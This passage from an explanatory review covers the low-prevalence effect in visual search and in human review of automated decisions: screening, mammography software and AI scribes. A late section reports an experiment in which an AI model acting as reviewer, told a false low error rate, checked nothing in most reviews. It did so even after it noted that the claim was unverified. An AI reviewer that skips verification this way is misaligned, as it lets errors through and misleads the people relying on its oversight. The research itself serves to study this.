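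Rarity slowed people less under this scheme than in a separate experiment where every target earned two points. The evidence that the higher rewards also reduced misses is weaker. One test of the difference between the experiments was significant (p = .019), but another was not (p = .13). The researchers chose these tests after seeing the results, and different people took part in the two experiments.

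Time off may be a better reward than a few points towards a lottery. Wolfe and colleagues had people collect many objects of several kinds from each display, and the more points they earned, the sooner the session ended. People preferred rare objects when those were worth more. However, that task contained many valuable objects, whereas a baggage screener could work for years without finding a bomb and earning the bonus.

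### Asking which object looks most like the target

One remedy is to change the searchers' task. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor, Hilchey and colleagues (2022) asked people to pick the object most similar to the target on every trial, whether or not a target was there. With ordinary instructions, people showed a strong low-prevalence effect. With this "similarity search", the researchers detected no effect in any of three experiments (41, 40 and 44 participants).

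The method requires people to pick an object on every trial, so they no longer make the two decisions in Wolfe and Van Wert's model, which are whether an object is good enough to count as a target and whether to give up and answer "absent". People choose the actual target on most of the trials that have one, which shows that they can find rare targets when they have to pick something.

People asked to choose the object most similar to the target also pick something from every display that has no target. If one bag in 1,000 at a checkpoint held a weapon, the screener would mark an object in each of the other 999, and somebody would still have to decide which objects were dangerous. Gillies and Kosovicheva tested this second step in 2025 by asking people first to choose the most similar object and then to say whether it was the target. The low-prevalence effect returned in the second answer.

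If people have already picked out an object and still reject it more often when targets are rare, as in that result, they cannot have missed it by stopping too soon. More likely, they are using a stricter criterion for accepting it. In Becker and colleagues' eye-tracking results, by contrast, probes mainly reduced misses of targets that people had never looked at. Similarity search may improve how people look for targets without changing how they judge what they find.

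### Two readers, or different readers

A second reader can improve discrimination as well as shift the criterion, if the two readers make different mistakes. The table shows the results for two readers with independent errors who, like the radiologists in the clinic, each miss 30% of cancers and call back 20% of healthy women.

| Rule for calling a woman back | Cancers missed | Healthy women called back | d′ |
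|---|---|---|---|
| One reader decides | 30% | 20% | 1.37 |
| Either of two readers wants to | 9% | 36% | 1.70 |
| Both readers want to | 51% | 4% | 1.73 |
| A third reader decides if two disagree | 22% | 10% | 2.04 |

The last rule reduces both kinds of error. If the readers always missed the same cancers and suspected the same healthy women, every row would match the first, and the extra readers would add cost without reducing errors.

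Researchers disagree about how independent two searchers' errors are. Chen and Howe report that in the 2007 experiments, when one member of a pair missed a target, the other usually missed it too. Becker and colleagues also count the paired search as a failure, but Kunar and colleagues count it as a success. Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips found in 2021 that double reading reduced misses in a simulated mammogram search.

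The choice of images may explain some of this. *Errors in visual search* found that people missed easy-to-see targets almost at random, so a second person would often find what the first had missed. They missed hard-to-see targets more consistently, and a second person might well have trouble with the same ones. Kunar and colleagues design their mammograms so that volunteers can easily recognize a mass once they look at it, whereas the objects in an X-ray image of a bag can hide one another.

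Two people can also divide the work by type of target instead of both looking for everything. Menneer and colleagues found that, at low prevalence, this led to fewer misses than having one person search for all the types. Searching for several types at once makes people less accurate, as Godwin and colleagues found with weapons and bombs, and specializing avoids this source of errors.

#### Choosing people who miss less

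Employers could also select people who are less prone to the effect. Peltier and Becker's study of 141 people found that individual differences predict how well somebody searches for rare targets. In 2024, Goodhew and Edwards found a smaller low-prevalence effect in older adults, who searched for longer before giving up.

Much more work would be needed to turn these findings into a hiring test. Older adults may gain their advantage by spending more time on each display, which a checkpoint with a queue may not allow. The people selected would also still be subject to the effect. Selection would work best alongside a measure of performance on the job, such as how well screeners detect fake weapons, which predicted success in covert tests at the European airport that Buser studied.

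### Remedies in professional hands

Most of these experiments used students or other volunteers and prevalences between 2% and 10%, which are several times the rate of cancer in screening and far above the rate of weapons at airports. The experiments on bursts are the main exception to the use of volunteers. Wolfe and colleagues found that newly trained airport officers continued to find more weapons after a session in which weapons were common. Chen and Howe report that the officers' sensitivity improved as well as their criterion, unlike that of the volunteers in the 2007 experiment, and that the same was true of cytologists who judged photographs of cervical cells. Practice may explain part of the officers' improvement.

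Airports already use something similar to probe trials. Threat image projection systems add an image of a fake gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Once the screener detects it, the system displays a message that it was fake. Many countries require such a system. Managers use it to train screeners and to identify those who need further training because their detection rate falls below a standard.

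Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners detected more threats at airports with the system than at airports without it. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. This comparison is weaker than an experiment that switched the images on and off for the same people, because airports that adopted the system may have differed in other ways, such as the quality of their training.

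The letter experiments suggest two reasons why fake weapons might help screeners only a little. First, fake weapons appeared on only 2.9% of images at the European airport, whereas a quarter of all displays in Becker and colleagues' first experiment had a target once the probes were included. Second, probes helped students only with the letters that appeared in them, while real threats come in many shapes. Fake guns might do little to help screeners detect an unusual bomb, unless screeners respond to weapons as a single category.

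The 2007 bursts offer some hope on the second point, because the guns and knives in them differed from the ones people had to find when targets were rare. Settling the matter for professional screeners would take data on which fake images they see and which real or test items they then miss. The US government classifies that information as security-sensitive.

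## People checking automated decisions that are mostly correct

Some reviewers check the work of automated systems. A bank employee confirms loan decisions made by software, a moderator looks over posts that a filter has cleared, and a doctor signs a note that an AI system has drafted. Their targets are the system's errors, so target prevalence is the system's error rate. A miss means approving a wrong decision, and a false alarm means objecting to a correct one.

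If the low-prevalence effect applies to people who review automated decisions, they should miss a larger share of errors when the system is more reliable. Experiments with such reviewers provide direct evidence for only some of the steps in this argument.

| Step | Evidence from people checking automation |
|---|---|
| The system is usually right, so its errors are rare | Depends on the system: doctors often find errors in AI-written notes |
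| Reviewers come to expect correct decisions | Indirect: people noticed fewer failures when a system's reliability stayed constant |
| They check less thoroughly | Some: readers looked at less of an image when software would help them afterwards |
| They demand more evidence before objecting | Inferred from laboratory search |
| They let a larger share of errors through | Partial: wrong computer marks did more harm when targets were rare |

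### A hypothetical example

Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and a person reviews all of them. The table compares two systems, using invented miss rates.

| | 1% of decisions wrong | 0.1% of decisions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 10 |
| Share the reviewer misses | 30% | 50% |
| Errors caught | 70 | 5 |
| Errors that get through | 30 | 5 |

The better system is safer because five errors get through instead of 30, but the reviewer catches only five errors instead of 70. At 30 seconds per decision, reviewing either system's decisions takes about 83 hours. That works out to almost 17 hours per error caught with the better system, and a little over an hour with the other.

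Most of this decline occurs because there are fewer errors to catch. A reviewer who still missed only 30% would catch seven of the ten errors, so the higher miss rate accounts for only two of the 65 fewer catches. The higher miss rate matters more to an organization that tests its reviewers when errors are common and relies on the result after they become rare, because it would expect three errors to get through when the actual number would be five.

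A more accurate system could be less safe only if its reviewers' miss rate rose by a larger factor than its error rate fell. If the error rate halved, for example, the miss rate would have to more than double. In the 2005 tool search, the miss rate rose only about fourfold while prevalence fell fiftyfold.

### Watching a system that seldom fails

In 1993, aviation researchers Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested how well people notice an automatic system's failures. After about 20 minutes, people detected failures substantially less well if the system's reliability had been constant than if it had varied. The researchers attributed this to "complacency", meaning that people relied on the system and stopped monitoring it closely.

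The result fits the idea that people learn what to expect from a system, since they have less chance to form a stable expectation when its reliability varies. But the study compared constant with varying reliability, so it does not show how the miss rate changes as failures become rarer.

When monitoring the system was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or varied. Complacency differs from the low-prevalence effect in this respect, because volunteers miss rare tools even when searching is their only task. Complacency may depend more on how people divide their attention, since someone with several jobs has good reason to look less often at the one that seldom requires action.

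Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, had the automation fail only once. One group did three flight-simulation tasks at once (tracking, managing fuel and monitoring the engines). A second group only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. People with all three tasks were worse at noticing the one automation failure than at noticing engine malfunctions when they had manual control.

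In this group and in the vigilance group, more people noticed the failure when it came in the first 10 minutes of the 30-minute session than in the last 10. They may have increasingly expected nothing to fail, or they may have shown an ordinary vigilance decrement. Neither explanation accounts for the people who only monitored the engines, who did equally well in both periods. Each person had only one failure to notice, so these comparisons are more open to chance than a miss rate based on many targets per person.

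### Software that marks suspicious areas

Computer-aided detection software marks areas of a medical image that may show disease. The person reading the image has to decide whether each mark is right and whether the software missed anything. American regulators approved the software for mammograms in the late 1990s. Later studies often found little benefit, though more recent AI systems have performed about as well as a second human reader.

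In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (2017), Kunar, Watson and colleagues had volunteers search mammograms with software that marked possible cancers. The volunteers missed fewer cancers when the software marked them correctly, but they missed a large proportion when it was wrong. The researchers proposed that people rely too much on the marks and so fail to find a visible cancer that the software has not highlighted.

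#### How often the software was wrong

In a later experiment, Kunar (2022, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*) showed 20 volunteers 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which had a cancerous mass pasted in. The experimenter had placed red boxes in advance to serve as the software's marks.

| | Images with cancer | Images without cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
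| Marked | 80 (60 with the mark on the cancer) | 225 | 26% |
| Not marked | 20 | 675 | 2.9% |

The marks were wrong on 265 of the 1,000 images, so errors overall were not rare. Most were marks on healthy tissue. The more dangerous error, a cancer with no mark, occurred on only 40 images (4%).

People missed the fewest cancers when the mark was on the cancer, more when it was elsewhere, and the most when there was no mark. The last result fits the low-prevalence effect, because unmarked images were much less likely to contain a cancer than marked ones. But the marks also showed people where to look, so the pattern may have little to do with prevalence.

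Targets are more common among the cases an automated system flags than among the rest, so flagging should weaken the low-prevalence effect for flagged cases and strengthen it for the others. If people review only flagged cases, they see targets more often, but nobody catches the errors in unflagged cases.

#### When to show the software's answer

Kunar also compared ways of presenting the marks. In one session, the marks appeared with the image. In another, volunteers first gave their own answer and could then ask to see the marks. Volunteers missed fewer cancers when the marks appeared automatically (26% versus 32%), but made more false alarms (30% versus 17%). When they had the choice, they asked for the marks on only 34% of images.

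The volunteers may not have searched very carefully. Each session took about two hours, and Kunar excluded one volunteer because 82.5% of that person's answers in one condition took less than a fifth of a second. Of the other volunteers' data, 14.3% were outliers.

In a second experiment, volunteers always answered first and then always saw the marks. They missed fewer cancers than when the marks appeared with the image, particularly when the marks were wrong, and did not raise more false alarms. Reviewers of automated decisions might likewise do better if they reached their own conclusion before seeing the system's. But they would have to do the whole task themselves, which would eliminate most of the time saved by automation.

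Answering before seeing the software's marks does not guarantee a careful search either. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of an image when the marks would appear afterwards than when they had no software. Du-Crow and colleagues suggest that people treat the software as a safety net.

#### The machine's answer as evidence

People searching for a tool in the laboratory without an aid get no suggestion that the display is empty, but a reviewer usually sees the system's decision and perhaps a persuasive explanation for it. In the 2017 experiments, people who searched for several kinds of mass made more false alarms when the marks were wrong and were more likely to misidentify a mass outside the marked area.

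This influence should raise misses at any error rate, but it will enlarge the low-prevalence effect only if people find a system more persuasive when it seldom errs. That seems likely, and some evidence fits it. Kunar describes experiments by Drew and colleagues in which people used software to search for a T among Ls. The software's incorrect marks did more harm when Ts were rare than when they were common, but less when people had to click on an area to see the software's recommendation.

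In the 2017 experiments, however, the researchers observed no low-prevalence effect when volunteers searched for a range of masses with marks to help them. The marks may have guided people's answers so strongly that prevalence had little further influence. The experiments had about two dozen volunteers each, so they could also have missed a modest effect.

#### Making the software more accurate

Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, varied how often the software was right. About 640 people each searched 200 mammograms, 12 of which showed cancer. Depending on the group, the software marked 4, 8 or 10 of the 12 correctly, so 4%, 2% or 1% of all images had a cancer without a correct mark. In every group, it also marked a quarter of the healthy images.

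People missed fewer cancers as the software became more accurate. This is consistent with the low-prevalence effect, because the researchers compared misses of all cancers, most of which the better software had marked. Suppose that people find 95% of correctly marked cancers with either system. Of the cancers the software gets wrong, they find 60% when it is right about four of the 12, but only 40% when it is right about ten. They would then miss 3.4 cancers with the worse software and 1.7 with the better one. Total misses would halve, even though the share of the software's errors that people failed to catch rose from 40% to 60%.

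Testing this directly would require counting misses separately for the cancers the software got wrong. At the highest accuracy, each person saw only two such cancers, so the estimate would be rough even with about 100 people in each group.

Half of the groups with software also learned how accurate it was. This did not affect misses, but people who knew the accuracy made more false alarms when the software was right about four or eight of the cancers, and their d′ was lower overall.

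### Reviewing text that an AI system has drafted

AI scribes are programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. At least some current products do not fit the assumption that errors are rare. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report an audit of 565 notes from three commercial scribes, in which 31.3% of the notes had at least one verified failure.

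Doctors also notice errors often. In the survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of the British general practitioners who used such tools said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation, and 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation. These figures leave out errors the doctors missed. About half of the users considered the errors insignificant or minor.

The same errors can be common when counted by note and rare when counted by fact. For a different set of consultations, Fox and colleagues listed the core facts a note should contain, which averaged about 25 to 33 per consultation. If each faulty note in the audit had one wrong or missing fact out of 28, only about one fact in 90 would be wrong or missing. A doctor who expects something to be wrong in a third of notes may still expect the next sentence to be right. The search experiments do not show which expectation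 would matter more.

Human review can remove many errors when errors are common. According to *For the record*, a review of research on AI documentation, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This result does not show how well doctors would catch errors if only one note in 100 had one.

#### Errors that leave nothing to see

A reviewer of text also has less clearly defined targets than a person searching for a tool. A wrong dose is plainly an error, but a sentence that makes a diagnosis sound more certain than it was may or may not be one. Omissions, which leave nothing on the page to correct, made up 54% to 86% of all errors in three audits of AI scribes that Fox and colleagues cite.

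Vagueness about what counts as an error could make the low-prevalence effect larger or smaller. The effect should grow if reviewers find it hard to tell errors from acceptable text, because an ideal observer relies more on the base rate when the evidence is weak. But when blue dots became rare in an experiment, people widened their idea of "blue", at least without feedback. A reviewer who finds few real errors might similarly start objecting to harmless wording, which would shrink the effect or even reverse it.

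Omissions seem harder to spot than wrong statements, but the evidence from people is mixed. *For the record* notes that reviewers may find it particularly hard to recognize what is missing. But Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues with planted errors, in which physicians caught omissions at about the same rate as objective errors.

AI models that review notes are worse at detecting omissions than added or altered statements. Fox and colleagues gave such models pairs of notes that were identical except for an error in one of them. The models rated the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%. They did better when asked to list the facts in the conversation and then check the note for each one, but the better of two such methods still detected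 only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. A checklist might also help people, but these tests included no human reviewers.

### An AI model as the reviewer

Checking less when errors are rare can be the right decision. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a reviewer should spend on each draft to keep the total cost as low as possible. Suppose that a reviewer takes κ (kappa) minutes on average to find an error that is there, and that the chance of not yet having found it falls exponentially with time. Fixing an error costs R minutes, and an error that gets through costs c minutes later. If a share q of the drafts contain an error, the best checking time satisfies:

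q × (share of errors missed) = κ / (c − R)

The right side does not depend on q, so as the drafts improve, the reviewer should check less and miss a larger share of the errors, and the same number get through. Lijo's example sets κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, which makes the right side 0.85%. The table applies the formula to 10,000 drafts.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time per draft | Share of errors missed | Errors that get through |
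|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8% | 85 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 85 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 85 |
| 0.5% | None | 100% | 50 |

In this model, until the drafts are so good that checking is no longer worthwhile, improving them saves the reviewer time but does not reduce the number of errors that get through. This result depends on the reviewer knowing the true error rate and considering the full harm from missed errors, which often falls on somebody else.

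Lijo then tested some of the model's predictions with AI as both drafter and reviewer, so the results are not evidence about people. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted short briefs containing nine figures from company filings, and the experimenter planted a wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up each figure. It was told to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine figures would therefore take 27 minutes, which was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error.

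When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more figures as errors became more common, but it almost always checked either none of them or all of them. It checked no figures in three-quarters of its reviews at an error rate of 2%, and every figure in all of its reviews at 10% and above.

When Lijo told the model reviewer that 3% of drafts had an error, though the true rate was 30%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. No errors got through when it was given the correct rate. Instructing the model to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified did not help. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that instruction, it described the 3% rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

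Whenever the AI reviewer looked up a line that revealed a wrong figure, it corrected it. It missed errors only when it didn't check, so it showed something like early stopping but no sign of a stricter criterion. The experiment cannot show whether the reviewer would miss a larger share of errors as they became rarer, because none of the drafts had a planted error at the true rate of 2%, and only one did at 5%. The reviewer also got the error rate and the costs from its instructions, whereas people seem to learn prevalence mostly from the cases they see.

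### Reviewers who never hear about their misses

Reviewers of automated decisions often get no feedback, which should shrink the low-prevalence effect, as it did in the driving experiments. But reviewers may still know errors are rare, for example because the vendor has told them the system is 99% accurate.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an earlier experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. The students learned in advance how common cancerous cells would be and received feedback only during practice. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51.1% of them.

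At 10% prevalence, the majority answer of seven students had a higher miss rate than a single student. If each reviewer misses more than half of the targets, a majority vote will usually miss them too. With independent errors and an individual miss rate of 51.1%, a majority of seven would miss about 52%. A company that has several people vote on an AI system's decisions could therefore make its review worse if errors are rare enough.

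The effect could be larger when reviewers hear about their false alarms but not their misses, as may be the case for airport screeners. Suppose the reviewer in the worked example also objects to 0.5% of the correct decisions, or about 50 out of 10,000. When 1% of decisions are wrong, the reviewer catches 70 errors, and about 41% of the objections are mistaken. When 0.1% are wrong, the reviewer catches five, and about 91% are mistaken.

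An organization can give reviewers more balanced feedback by mixing cases with known answers into their work. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues on a medical image labeling platform, people missed fewer cancerous cells when half of these known cases were cancerous, even though only 20% of the other images were.
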